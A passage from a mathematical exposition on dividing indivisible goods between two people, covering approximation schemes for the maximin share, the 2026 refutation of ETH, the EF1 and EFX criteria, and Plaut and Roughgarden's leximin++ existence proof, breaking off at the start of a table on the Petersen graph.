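She doesn't need rounding if a single good is worth at least half the total. She puts that good in one bundle and everything else in the other. No cut is better, because the bundle without that good can never be worth more than all the remaining goods.

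Otherwise the most valuable good is worth less than $V/2$. The lower bound on the maximin share, half of what remains after subtracting that good, then puts her share $\mu_1$ above $V/4$. She picks the unit

$$u = \frac{\varepsilon V}{4m}$$

and rounds every value down to a multiple of it. Each good loses less than $u$, so all $m$ goods together lose less than $mu = \varepsilon V/4$, which is less than $\varepsilon\mu_1$. In her true maximin partition, both bundles are therefore still worth more than $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_1$ after rounding. The dynamic programme finds the best cut for the rounded values, so the worse bundle in that cut is worth at least as much. Its true value can only be higher, since she rounded down.

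In units of $u$, the total is at most $4m/\varepsilon$, so the programme takes about $2m^2/\varepsilon$ steps. For 100 goods and a loss of at most 1 percent, that is about 2 million steps, even if the values have 250 digits.

Such a method is a fully polynomial approximation scheme because its running time is polynomial in both the input length and $1/\varepsilon$. Halving the permitted loss only doubles the work. Chen, Lian, Mao and Zhang have since reduced the time for PARTITION to roughly $n + 1/\varepsilon$, as Jin and Mao report. In 1997, Gerhard Woeginger showed in a paper about assigning jobs to machines that a polynomial-time scheme exists for any number of bundles. Its running time is polynomial for each fixed accuracy but can grow very fast as the permitted loss shrinks. When the number of bundles is unlimited, the problem is strongly NP-hard, so a fully polynomial scheme would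 imply that P equals NP.

This is consistent with the hardness of PARTITION. To guarantee an exact answer with whole-number values, the cutter must keep the permitted loss below one unit of value, so $\varepsilon$ must be below $1/\mu_1$. The number of steps then exceeds $2m^2\mu_1$, so the running time again grows with the size of the values.

The approximation weakens only the cutter's guarantee, from $\mu_1$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_1$. If her maximin share is worth 100,000 dollars and she accepts a loss of 1 percent, she may end up 1,000 dollars short of it. The chooser still gets his full maximin share and envies nobody, because his guarantee holds for any cut. If he values the goods exactly as she does, he gains every dollar by which her cut falls short of the best one. When the cutter makes the cut herself instead of reporting her values to a mediator, she both decides how much computing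 to do and bears any loss from stopping early.

### What "exponential" means here

Of the two exact methods, the dynamic programme takes time exponential in the number of digits per value, and meeting in the middle takes time exponential in the number of goods. Each method takes subexponential time in the length of the whole input on some inputs, and a combination of the two ideas does so on all inputs.

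Suppose writing down all the values takes $N$ binary digits. Fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ goods can have values longer than $\sqrt{N}$ digits, so the cutter can list every bundle of these goods in at most $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ steps. The other goods are each worth less than $2^{\sqrt{N}}$, so the dynamic programme can list their reachable sums in about $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ steps, times a polynomial factor. She then matches the two lists as before. The total number of steps is much less than exponential in $N$. For an input of 10,000 binary digits, the exponent is around 100 instead of 10,000, though this is still far too slow for a computer.

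NP-hardness alone does not rule out a faster method than these, because it is compatible with running times between polynomial and exponential in the number of goods $m$, such as $2^{\sqrt{m}}$. For a long time, the argument that the running time must be exponential in $m$ relied on ETH, the hypothesis that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. The translation into long numbers produces about twice as many goods as there are variables and conditions together, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had shown that one may assume the number of conditions is proportional to $n$. An algorithm for the cutter that took fewer than $2^{cm}$ steps for every $c > 0$ would therefore have solved 3-SAT fast enough to contradict ETH.

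That argument ended with the refutation of ETH in October 2026. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of the company's 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, without human input, and OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

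$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Several people quickly found shorter arguments, and by 28 November one was simple enough for Cook (2026) to call it *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The refutation does not give the cutter a faster method. To use a 3-SAT algorithm, she would have to translate her numbers into true-or-false conditions, whereas the hardness proof translates conditions into numbers. Adding up $m$ numbers of $m$ digits each involves roughly $m^2$ digits, and the natural translation needs a variable for each of them. An algorithm that is slightly better than exponential in $m^2$ is far slower than meeting in the middle. Fortnow makes this point about SUBSET-SUM, and adds that the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The cutter may well need exponential time in the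 number of goods, but the refutation removes the standard reason for believing this.

The claim that the dynamic programme is almost optimal has lost similar support. Jin and Mao called their running time almost optimal because SETH, a stronger version of ETH, ruled out any algorithm as fast as $n + \Delta^{0.99}$. SETH implies ETH, so the refutation of ETH also refuted SETH, within two weeks of the date on their paper.

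In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, suggested instead the weaker assumption that, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{n^c})$ time. This would still rule out a polynomial-time method for the cutter. A formula with $n$ variables has at most on the order of $n^3$ different conditions, so the translation into numbers would give a lower bound of roughly $2^{m^{c/3}}$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial but is far below $2^{m/2}$.

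As of 24 November 2026, no one knew whether P equals NP, and so whether the cutter has a polynomial-time method. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of ETH, and raised it by one point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

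## EFX, 2016: Caragiannis and co-authors' criterion and its relation to the maximin share

Some researchers have asked how far envy between two people can be reduced when they cannot split the goods, rather than what share each can be guaranteed. The best-known criterion of this kind, EFX, dates from 2016. It is closely related to the maximin share for two agents with additive values, although the two definitions look very different.

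### Envy up to one good

The mildest requirement is envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. An allocation is EF1 if, whenever agent $i$ envies agent $j$, there is some good $g$ in $A_j$ such that

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}).$$

Nobody actually takes the good away. The removal is only a way of measuring how large the envy is.

Budish proposed the criterion in 2011, but in 2004 Lipton, Markakis, Mossel and Saberi had already published a method that achieves it, with a different property in mind. As Plaut and Roughgarden explain, the method hands out the goods one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies. If two agents envy each other, they swap bundles and both are better off, so the method can always continue. A new good can cause envy only towards the agent who receives it, and removing that good would end the envy. The method works for all monotone valuations and takes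 polynomial time.

When values are additive, the agents can take turns picking their favourite remaining good. The agent who picks second values each of her picks at least as much as the good the other agent picks next, so she would not envy him if his first pick were removed.

EF1 is easy to achieve partly because it permits so many divisions. Suppose two heirs both value a house at 100, a television at 10 and a toothbrush at 1. If they take turns, the first heir gets the house and the toothbrush, and the second gets the television. This division is EF1, because without the house the first heir would have only the toothbrush. Yet the first heir has no obvious claim to the toothbrush, and giving it to the second would make the division less unequal. EF1 does prevent the first heir from taking both the house and the television, because the second would still envy the first even if the house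 were removed.

*Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2018) uses three goods in the same pattern to show how much envy EF1 can leave. If the house is worth a million instead of 100, the allocation is still EF1, but removing the toothbrush leaves the second heir envying a bundle worth 100,000 times as much as her own.

### The least valuable good

A stricter test is to remove the toothbrush instead of the house. Caragiannis, Kurokawa, Moulin, Procaccia, Shah and Wang, in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proposed this test in 2016, in a paper mainly about a rule that maximises the product of the agents' values. They named it "envy freeness up to the least valued good" and abbreviated it to EFX. An allocation is EFX in their sense if, for both agents,

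$$v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \le v_i(A_i) \quad \text{whenever } g \in A_j \text{ and } v_i(g) > 0.$$

EFX uses the same inequality as EF1 but requires it to hold for every good that agent $i$ values, not just for one. With additive values, checking the least valuable of these goods is enough, because removing any other leaves the envied bundle worth no more. The criterion is now usually called envy-freeness up to any good, where "any" means "whichever one you choose".

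The heirs' allocation fails this test because the second heir values the house at 100 and her television at 10. The only EFX divisions give the house to one heir and both the television and the toothbrush to the other. The heir without the house still envies the other, but the other's bundle contains only the house, so removing it eliminates the envy.

Caragiannis and colleagues could not determine whether an EFX allocation always exists for any number of agents, and called this an "enigmatic open question". In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026), Caragiannis still calls EFX "the property that we have that is closest to fairness".

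The idea had appeared two years before the 2016 paper, under the name "near envy-freeness". Gourvès, Monnot and Tlilane defined it in *Near Fairness in Matroids* for a more general setting that includes problems such as a national museum lending works to new branches in several towns, with limits on how many statues, paintings and pots it will lend. When there are no such limits and every good must go to someone, near envy-freeness means that removing any good from the envied bundle ends the envy. They contrasted this with Budish's criterion, which requires only that the bundle contain some good whose removal ends the envy.

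Gourvès and colleagues also proved that two agents with additive values can always use divide and choose to find a nearly envy-free division in polynomial time, and conjectured that such divisions exist for any number of agents. The survey *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) lists their method among the algorithms for EFX, but in 2017 Plaut and Roughgarden wrote that they knew of no earlier results on the subject.

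### Goods worth nothing to the envious agent

The condition $v_i(g) > 0$ in the 2016 definition means that the removal test ignores goods the envious agent considers worthless. Plaut and Roughgarden dropped this condition, so in their version the envy must disappear whichever good one removes, even a worthless one. Near envy-freeness was already this strict, because it also considers every good in the envied bundle.

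If an agent values every good, the two versions are identical for her. Otherwise the later version is harder to satisfy. With additive values, removing a worthless good from another agent's bundle does not reduce the bundle's value, so the later version requires that she not envy anyone whose bundle contains a good worthless to her.

When valuations are not additive, the original wording can exempt goods that matter a great deal. Suppose a camera and two identical lenses are each worth nothing alone, but the camera with at least one lens is worth 20. One agent gets all three goods and the other gets nothing. The original condition exempts every good because none has value alone, so the allocation passes. It fails under the later version because removing one lens leaves a bundle still worth 20.

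Caragiannis and colleagues defined EFX for additive values, where this cannot happen. Amanatidis and colleagues kept the original version in 2018. Papers on general valuations now mostly use Plaut and Roughgarden's version. Authors who need to distinguish the two often call the later one EFX₀, as in *Envy-freeness up to one item* (2020) and in Qin (2026), *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS*.

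### The pairwise maximin share

The 2016 paper introduced EFX together with another criterion, the pairwise maximin share. Agent $i$ pools her own bundle with that of one other agent $j$, cuts the pool into two bundles, and imagines receiving the worse one. If $P$ stands for the pool $A_i \cup A_j$, the allocation meets the criterion when, against every other agent, she already has at least the best she could secure in this way:

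$$\max_{S \subseteq P} \; \min\{v_i(S),\, v_i(P \setminus S)\} \;\le\; v_i(A_i).$$

With three agents, the pairwise test differs from the ordinary maximin share. Suppose they divide five equally valuable goods. Any split into three bundles leaves one with at most one good, so everyone's maximin share is one good, and a division into three, one and one gives everyone their share. But an agent with one good could pool it with the bundle of three and make two bundles of two, so the division fails the pairwise test. Caragiannis and colleagues also found an allocation that passes the pairwise test without giving every agent her maximin share, so neither criterion implies the other. In *Simultaneously Satisfying MXS and EFL* (2024), it was still an open question whether an allocation that passes the pairwise test always exists.

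With two agents, the pairwise share equals the maximin share $\mu_i$, because pooling both bundles gives back the whole set of goods, $A_1 \cup A_2 = M$. Any theorem about the pairwise share therefore also applies to the maximin share in this case.

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* proves the most important such theorem in its 2019 journal version. For any number of agents with additive values, an allocation that passes the pairwise test is EFX in the original sense. Two agents with additive values can always both get their maximin shares by divide and choose, so an EFX allocation always exists for them, though the paper left the general question open.

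Caragiannis and co-authors noted that maximising the product of the agents' values is NP-hard even for two agents with identical additive values, because a fast method would also solve PARTITION. For two people, they also mentioned Adjusted Winner, an older procedure that the fair division website Spliddit was using at the time. It usually has to split one of the goods between the two people, so it doesn't work if that good is indivisible, like a piano.

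### Moving one good

The table compares the criteria with the maximin share for two agents with additive values. The last column gives the largest fraction of an agent's maximin share that each criterion alone guarantees her.

| Criterion | Does an agent with her full share always meet it? | Fraction of the share it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | No | 1 |
| EFX, later version | Only if she values every good | 2/3 |
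| EFX, original version | Yes | 2/3 |
| EF1 | Yes | 1/2 |

The proof that the maximin share implies the original EFX takes a single step. Let an agent with valuation $v$ have bundle $A$, worth at least her maximin share $\mu$, while the other agent has $B$. Suppose she is not satisfied in the EFX sense. Then $B$ contains a good $g$ that she values, and she would still envy the other agent without it, so $v(B \setminus \{g\}) > v(A)$. Now move $g$ from $B$ to $A$. Her own bundle gains value, since

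$$v(A \cup \{g\}) = v(A) + v(g) > v(A),$$

and what remains of $B$ is also worth more than $v(A)$. Both bundles in this new cut are therefore worth more than $\mu$. But $\mu$ is the most that the worse bundle in any cut can be worth, so this is impossible.

In the heirs' example, the EF1 allocation gives the heir with the television a bundle worth 10, slightly less than her maximin share of 11. Moving the toothbrush, the good that fails the EFX test, to her bundle would make up the difference.

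The proof uses additivity only to conclude that $g$ makes her bundle more valuable. It therefore works for any valuation in which an extra good always makes a bundle more valuable.

The argument fails under the later version of EFX if some goods are worthless. Suppose there are two goods, worth 2 and 0 to an agent, and the other agent gets both. Her maximin share is 0, because one bundle in any cut lacks the good worth 2, so she has her full share even with no goods. The allocation also satisfies the original version of EFX, which considers removing only the good worth 2. It fails the later version, because removing the worthless good leaves a bundle worth 2, which she still envies. Moving the worthless good to her bundle would not increase that bundle's value, so this failure does not contradict the definition of her maximin share.

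A cutter can avoid this without losing any value. After finding a maximin partition, she moves every good she considers worthless into the less valuable bundle, which leaves the value of both bundles unchanged. She can envy only the better bundle, and because it now contains only goods she values, the two versions of EFX impose the same condition on it. The rearranged maximin partition is therefore EFX in either sense.

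### How much of the share EFX secures

Every maximin partition of this kind is an EFX partition, so EFX is no harder to achieve than the maximin share. It is also a weaker guarantee. Suppose four goods are worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 to both agents. If one agent gets both goods worth 2 and the other gets both goods worth 1, the second agent has a bundle worth 2 and envies one worth 4. Removing either good from the envied bundle leaves 2, which is no more than she has, so the allocation is EFX. But she could have cut the goods into two bundles worth 3 each, so her maximin share is 3, which is more than she receives.

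Amanatidis and colleagues, who gave this example, also proved that it is a worst case for two agents with additive values. An agent with an EFX bundle always has at least two thirds of her maximin share, even under the original version of EFX. We can ignore the goods she considers worthless, since they affect neither her share nor the original test. Let $A$ be her bundle and $B$ the other agent's.

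If $B$ contains at most one good, then in any cut at least one bundle consists entirely of goods from $A$. That bundle is worth at most $v(A)$, so her maximin share is at most $v(A)$, and her bundle $A$ already gives her at least that much.

If $B$ contains two or more goods, its least valuable good $g$ is worth at most half of $v(B)$. Removing $g$ leaves at least half of $v(B)$, and EFX requires that what is left be worth no more than $v(A)$. So $v(B) \le 2v(A)$, and since her share is at most half the total,

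$$\mu \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(A) + v(B)\bigr) \;\le\; \tfrac{3}{2}\,v(A).$$

Rearranging gives $v(A) \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\mu$.

The worst case requires an envied bundle with exactly two goods of equal value. If $B$ contains $k$ goods that she values, the least valuable is worth at most $v(B)/k$, and the same calculation guarantees her a fraction

$$\frac{2(k-1)}{2k-1}$$

of her share. With three goods in $B$ this is 4/5, and with ten it is 18/19, or about 95 percent. Two siblings dividing a houseful of furniture would therefore lose little by settling for EFX, while a couple with two cars and two bicycles could lose a third.

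With two agents, EF1 guarantees each agent only half of her maximin share. If removing a good $g$ from the other agent's bundle $B$ ends her envy, then her own bundle $A$ satisfies $v(A) \ge v(B) - v(g)$, so $2v(A)$ is at least the value of all the goods except $g$. Her maximin share cannot exceed that value, because one bundle in any cut does not contain $g$. Goods worth 2, 1 and 1 show that the bound is exact. If one agent gets the good worth 2 and one of the others, the second agent has 1 and the allocation is EF1, but her maximin share is 2. *Achieving Maximin Share and EFX/EF1 Guarantees Simultaneously* (2024) shows that with $n$ agents, EF1 may guarantee no more than $1/n$ of the share.

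The figure of two thirds also appears in the theory of scheduling, and Qin proved that this is no coincidence. Suppose each good is a job whose length equals its value to our agent, and each bundle is a machine. The owner of each job wants to run it on a machine with as little total work as possible. An owner with job $g$ on the busier machine $B$ has no reason to switch to machine $A$ if

$$v(B) \le v(A) + v(g),$$

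which is the EFX condition with $v(g)$ moved to the other side. EFX cuts are therefore the stable schedules, in which no owner would gain by moving a job. The maximin share is the most work that a central planner could put on the less busy machine.

The four goods above correspond to a stable schedule with 4 units of work on one machine and 2 on the other, although the planner could have put 3 on each. For two machines, the planner's result is at most 3/2 times that of a stable schedule, and the inverse of this ratio is the two thirds in the theorem. Qin shows that the figure is the same for both versions of EFX and that it falls no lower than 10/17, about 0.59, as the number of agents grows.

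### When values are not additive

None of these fractions holds for general monotone valuations. In the square of four goods, where one agent wants a complete column and the other a complete row, dividing the goods by column leaves the second agent with nothing of value, though his maximin share is 1. This allocation is envy-free, so it satisfies both versions of EFX.

If the valuations are subadditive, the later version of EFX again guarantees each agent a fraction of her maximin share, in this case at least half. Suppose an agent with valuation $v$ receives $A$, the other agent receives $B$, and the first agent's maximin partition is $(S, T)$. If one side of that partition contains all of $B$, the other side lies inside $A$ and is worth at most $v(A)$, so she has her full share. Otherwise both sides contain part of $B$. The part in $S$ is missing at least one good from $B$, so by EFX it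 is worth at most $v(A)$ to her. The rest of $S$ comes from $A$ and is also worth at most $v(A)$. By subadditivity, $S$ is worth at most $2v(A)$, so she has at least half her share.

She is not guaranteed more than half her maximin share, even if her valuation is submodular. In the example of two cars and two pianos, the chooser who wanted one of each got half his maximin share but did not envy the other agent, because both bundles were worth the same to him. EFX alone therefore does not guarantee the two thirds that two agents with submodular valuations can always get.

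Receiving the maximin share does not guarantee EFX either. Suppose an agent values a piano at 5 and each of two identical umbrellas at 1, but needs only one umbrella, so the second adds nothing to the first. In any cut, the side without the piano is worth at most 1 to her, so her maximin share is 1. If she gets one umbrella and the other agent gets the piano and the second umbrella, she has her maximin share. But removing the other agent's umbrella leaves the piano, which she values at 5. This violates even the original version of EFX, because an umbrella by itself is worth something to her.

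The proof for additive values would now move the second umbrella to her side, but her bundle would still be worth exactly 1, so there is no contradiction. Both ways of placing that umbrella give maximin partitions, but only the one with the umbrellas together and the piano by itself is EFX, so a cutter with such a valuation must choose it.

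## An EFX cut always exists: Plaut and Roughgarden's proof of 2017

A cutter with additive values can turn any maximin partition into an EFX partition by moving worthless goods to the poorer side. This may not work if her goods overlap or complement one another. In the piano and two umbrellas example, one maximin partition is EFX and another is not, so it isn't obvious that every valuation has an EFX partition. Plaut and Roughgarden proved in 2017 that every monotone valuation has one.

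### Two copies of the cutter

Plaut and Roughgarden reduce the problem to a single valuation. Suppose the cutter finds a split in which either bundle would satisfy EFX for her. The chooser takes the bundle he prefers, so he envies nobody, and the cutter keeps the other, which satisfies EFX for her by assumption. The cut depends only on the cutter's valuation, so she can divide the goods as if the chooser were an exact copy of herself. Therefore, if two agents with the same valuation always have an EFX allocation, so do any two agents.

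With only one valuation $v$, the test for an EFX partition is short. Let $L$ be the poorer bundle and $H$ the richer one, so that $v(L) \le v(H)$. An agent who holds $H$ envies nobody. An agent who holds $L$ is satisfied if

$$v(H \setminus \{g\}) \le v(L) \quad \text{for every good } g \in H.$$

This is the later, stricter version of EFX, in which removing any one good from the other bundle must eliminate envy, even if that good adds no value. The condition holds whenever the two bundles are worth the same.

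Goldberg and colleagues remark that the existence of such a cut is surprisingly non-trivial. Imitating the sliding knife, for instance, guarantees only EF1. The cutter lines up the goods and moves them one at a time from the right side to the left, until the left is worth at least as much as the right. She then gives the last good she moved to whichever side is worth less without it. Removing that good ends any envy, so the split is EF1 for every monotone valuation. But removing some other good may not end the envy, so the split may not be EFX. Suppose the goods are a toothbrush worth 1, a house worth 100 and a television worth 10, in that order. The house is the last good to move. Without it, the left side has the toothbrush and the right side has the television, so the house joins the toothbrush. The agent with the television still envies the other agent after the toothbrush is removed,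 because the house is worth more than the television.

### A good that adds nothing

If $H$ without $g$ is still worth more than $L$, a natural repair is to move $g$ to $L$. As in the proof for additive values, this makes the poorer bundle more valuable as long as every good always adds value, so every maximin partition is then EFX. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn sketch this argument in *EFX Exists for Three Agents* (2020) and expressly limit it to such goods.

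Plaut and Roughgarden give an example with two goods that shows why the limit matters. Let $a$ be a remote control and $b$ the television it works with, and let

$$v(\{a\}) = 0, \qquad v(\{b\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{a,b\}) = 2.$$

The cutter can separate the two goods or keep them together. Both splits are maximin partitions, because the poorer bundle is worth 0 either way. Keeping the goods together is not EFX, because the agent with nothing would still envy the other after the remote control was removed, since the television alone is worth 1. Moving the remote control to the empty bundle makes the split EFX, but the poorer bundle is still worth 0, so the argument above gives no contradiction.

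Moving the good always increases the size of the poorer bundle, but it may not increase the bundle's value. Informal accounts of the proof often miss this case. Hsu, for example, writes that both increase.

Several splits can tie for the best poorer bundle, and the usual tie-break is the leximin rule. It maximises the lowest value, then the second lowest among the splits that tie, and so on. Kurokawa and co-authors used it to allocate unused classrooms in Californian public schools to charter schools. In the television example, however, leximin picks the wrong split. It ranks values of 0 and 2 above values of 0 and 1, so one agent gets everything.

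Leximin can also fail under the less strict 2016 wording of EFX, which exempts the remote control because it is worth nothing by itself. In one example, the piano is worth 5 and the two umbrellas are worth 1 each, but the agent needs only one umbrella, and the piano and an umbrella together are worth 6. Leximin puts an umbrella on each side, for values of 1 and 6, rather than both umbrellas against the piano, for values of 1 and 5. Removing the umbrella from the richer bundle leaves the piano, which is still worth more than 1. This valuation is submodular, so the problem can occur even with diminishing returns.

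### The leximin++ ranking

Plaut and Roughgarden's solution is to count the goods in the poorer bundle before looking at the value of the richer one. They call the resulting rule leximin++. To compare two splits, the cutter goes through four steps and stops at the first difference:

1. The split whose poorer bundle is worth more ranks higher.
2. If those values are equal, the split with more goods in its poorer bundle ranks higher.
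3. If those numbers are also equal, the split whose richer bundle is worth more ranks higher.
4. If those values are equal too, the split with more goods in its richer bundle ranks higher.

When both bundles in a split are worth the same, she needs a fixed rule for which one counts as the poorer, such as the one with fewer goods. With only two bundles, the fourth step never breaks a tie, because if the poorer bundles of two splits have the same number of goods, so do the richer ones. The table shows how the two splits of the television and the remote control rank.

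| Split | Poorer bundle | Richer bundle | Leximin | Leximin++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ | value 0, one good | value 1, one good | second | first |
| $\varnothing$ and $\{a,b\}$ | value 0, no goods | value 2, two goods | first | second |

The second step of leximin++ settles the choice, because it ranks a bundle of one good above an empty bundle. It looks odd to count a remote control as a gain for an agent who has no television. The choice is also wasteful, since leximin++, unlike ordinary leximin, does not always give a Pareto efficient allocation.

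The count of goods works like a tiny bonus for each good. Let $v'(S) = v(S) + \varepsilon |S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of goods in $S$, and choose $\varepsilon$ so small that the bonuses total less than the smallest difference between two unequal bundle values. The bonuses can then break ties but never reverse a strict preference. Under $v'$ every good adds value, so the simple argument applies and every maximin partition for $v'$ is EFX for $v'$. Such a partition is also EFX for $v$, because any violation under $v$ is a strict inequality and would persist under $v'$. With a bonus of 0.01, the poorer bundle is worth 0.01 if the cutter separates the television from the remote control and 0 if she doesn't, so she separates them.

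Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn used small changes of this kind to remove ties from additive valuations. In *EFX Allocations* (2022), Akrami, Alon and colleagues extended the technique to general monotone valuations.

### The proof for two bundles

Take any split into a poorer bundle $L$ and a richer bundle $H$ that is not an EFX partition. Then $H$ contains a good $g$ with

$$v(H \setminus \{g\}) > v(L).$$

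Moving $g$ from $H$ to $L$ gives the bundles $L' = L \cup \{g\}$ and $H' = H \setminus \{g\}$. $H'$ is worth more than $L$ by the choice of $g$, and $L'$ is worth at least as much as $L$ because $v$ is monotone. That leaves two cases.

If $v(L') > v(L)$, both new bundles are worth more than the old poorer bundle. The lowest value has risen, so the new split ranks higher at the first step.

If $v(L') = v(L)$, then $v(H') > v(L')$, so $L'$ is the poorer bundle of the new split. It is worth the same as $L$ but contains one more good, so the new split ranks higher at the second step.

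Every split that is not EFX therefore has another split ranked above it. There are only $2^{m-1}$ ways to split $m$ goods into two bundles, and the ranking cannot cycle because it compares lists of four numbers in a fixed order. So some split has no other ranked above it, and that split is an EFX partition. Because the ranking compares the lowest value first, this split is also a maximin partition, which gives the cutter her full maximin share.

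Together with divide and choose, this proves that an EFX allocation of all the goods exists for any two agents with monotone valuations, identical or not. The goods may be substitutes, complements or a mixture of both.

Plaut and Roughgarden prove the part about identical valuations for any number of agents. Several bundles may then tie for the lowest value, and adding a good to one of them does not change the others. The comparison must continue past those unchanged bundles to reach a difference, so the full ranking compares every bundle in turn.

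The ranking must use the cutter's valuation for both bundles. Suppose two agents divide ten goods, each worth 1 to the first agent and 0.01 to the second, and a mediator applies leximin++ to the values the agents place on their own bundles. As long as the first agent has at least one good, the second agent's value is the lowest. The mediator therefore gives the second agent nine goods and the first agent one, and the first agent would still envy the second if any one good were removed from the second's bundle. If either agent cuts by their own valuation, each agent gets five goods.

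The proof also depends on monotonicity, which guarantees that adding $g$ does not make $L$ less valuable. Hsu reports an example by Bérczi and co-authors in which two agents have the same non-monotone valuation of three items and no allocation satisfies a version of EFX adapted to such valuations.

### Reaching an EFX cut by moving goods

The same argument gives a procedure, which *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) calls "PR repair", after Plaut and Roughgarden. The cutter starts with any split and, while some good violates the EFX condition, moves that good to the poorer bundle. Each move raises the split's rank, so no split comes up twice and the process must end. The table shows one possible sequence of moves for the piano and the umbrellas.

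| | Poorer bundle | Its value | Its size | Richer bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | 0 | 0 | piano, two umbrellas |
| After one move | one umbrella | 1 | 1 | piano, one umbrella |
| After two moves | two umbrellas | 1 | 2 | piano |

The first move raises the poorer bundle's value, and the second adds goods to it without changing that value. A cutter who starts with a maximin partition therefore ends with an EFX partition that still guarantees her maximin share.

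The cutter can also build the two bundles up from nothing. Chaudhury, Kavitha and colleagues (2019) used this method to prove existence for identical valuations in *A Little Charity Guarantees Almost Envy-Freeness*, and *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse* (2026) gives a short version. The cutter adds a good from the pool of unallocated goods to the poorer bundle. As long as she can remove some good from that bundle and still leave it worth more than the other, she returns that good to the pool. Each round either raises the value of the poorer bundle or allocates one more good without lowering the value of either bundle, so the pool eventually empties.

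Suppose the two umbrellas arrive first, and she puts one in each bundle. When the piano arrives, she adds it to one of the bundles. That bundle would be worth more than the other even without its umbrella, so she returns the umbrella to the pool and then adds it to the other bundle. Neither bundle loses value at any point, which makes the method useful when goods arrive one at a time.

A similar ranking works for a variant of EFX in which an agent's envy must disappear when any single good from the other bundle is added to her own. In *Understanding EFX Allocations* (2025), the cutter chooses the split whose richer bundle is worth the least, breaking ties in favor of the fewest goods in that bundle. If $L$ were still worth less than $H$ after gaining $g$, moving $g$ from $H$ to $L$ would give a better-ranked split, because the richer bundle would either be worth less or have the same value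 with one good fewer.

### What the theorem does not provide

The proof gives no efficient method for finding the cut. Goldberg and colleagues note that finding the top-ranked split is NP-hard even for two identical agents with additive values, because a method for finding it would also solve PARTITION. But an EFX partition need not be the top-ranked split, as the earlier example of goods worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 shows. The proof needs only a split that no single move can improve, and how quickly a cutter can find one depends on her valuation.

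The theorem also does not promise the chooser his maximin share. Akrami, Alon and colleagues identify a condition on his valuation that is enough to guarantee it. They call a valuation MMS-feasible if, for any set of goods and any two ways $(S, T)$ and $(X, Y)$ of splitting it,

$$\min\{v(S), v(T)\} \le \max\{v(X), v(Y)\}.$$

The condition is that in any cut, the agent values at least one bundle no less than the worse bundle of his own best cut. Additive valuations meet it, as do unit-demand valuations, in which a bundle is worth only its best good, and budget-additive valuations, in which a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values up to a fixed cap. The valuation of the chooser who wants one car and one piano does not meet it, because if the cars are in one bundle and the pianos in the other, either bundle gives him only half his share.

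He could still get his full share if he were the one to cut. He would put a car and a piano on each side, and the other agent, who values all four goods equally, would get her full share from either bundle. Alkassar and colleagues generalise this observation in a lemma that OpenAI's ChatGPT found while they were trying to prove a result about four agents. Each agent prepares an EFX partition that is also a maximin partition. If the first agent's cut leaves the second short of his share, they use the second agent's cut instead. Both cuts can fail only if each agent values both halves of their own cut more than either half of the other's. The lemma covers every pair of agents in which at least one has additive values, and every pair with identical valuations.

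In the square of four goods, one agent wants a complete column and the other wants a complete row. Their preferences conflict in this way, so whichever agent cuts, the other gets nothing of value.

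## When the cut takes exponentially many questions: lower bounds of 2018 to 2023

A cutter who keeps moving goods to the poorer bundle always reaches an EFX partition, but she may need a great many moves. In the same paper as their existence theorem, Plaut and Roughgarden proved that for some valuations, any method that works by asking for the values of bundles needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of goods. This holds even if the valuation is submodular.

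### Only the middle-sized bundles matter

Suppose there are $2k+1$ goods, and the cutter values a bundle $S$ at

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 2|S| & \text{if } |S| < k \\ 2k - \delta(S) & \text{if } |S| = k \\ 2k & \text{if } |S| > k. \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta(S)$ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and it can differ between bundles of $k$ goods. The valuation is submodular because the gain from an extra good never rises as the bundle grows. Each of the first $k-1$ goods adds 2, the next adds between 1 and 2, the one after that adds at most 1, and any further goods add nothing. Only questions about bundles of exactly $k$ goods are useful, since the formula gives the other values.

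Every EFX partition has $k$ goods on one side and $k+1$ on the other. If one side had fewer than $k$ goods, it would be worth at most $2k-2$. The other side would have at least $k+2$ goods, so it would still be worth $2k$ after losing any one of them.

In a split of $k$ goods against $k+1$ goods, the larger bundle is worth $2k$ and the smaller one slightly less. The split is therefore EFX exactly when the smaller bundle is worth at least as much as each of the $k+1$ bundles of $k$ goods that can be left after removing one good from the larger bundle.

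This condition can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each bundle of $k$ goods and a line between any two dots whose bundles have no good in common. This is called an odd Kneser graph, or $K(2k+1,k)$. A dot's neighbours are the bundles that the other side could have left after losing one good. An EFX partition is therefore a local maximum of the graph, a dot with no neighbour of higher value.

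### Five goods

With $k=2$ there are five goods and ten pairs, and the graph is the Petersen graph, in which each pair has three neighbours. The table gives one possible set of values for the goods $a$ to $e$. A single good is worth 2, and any set of three or more is worth 4.

| Pair | Value | Neighbours and their values |
|---|---|---|
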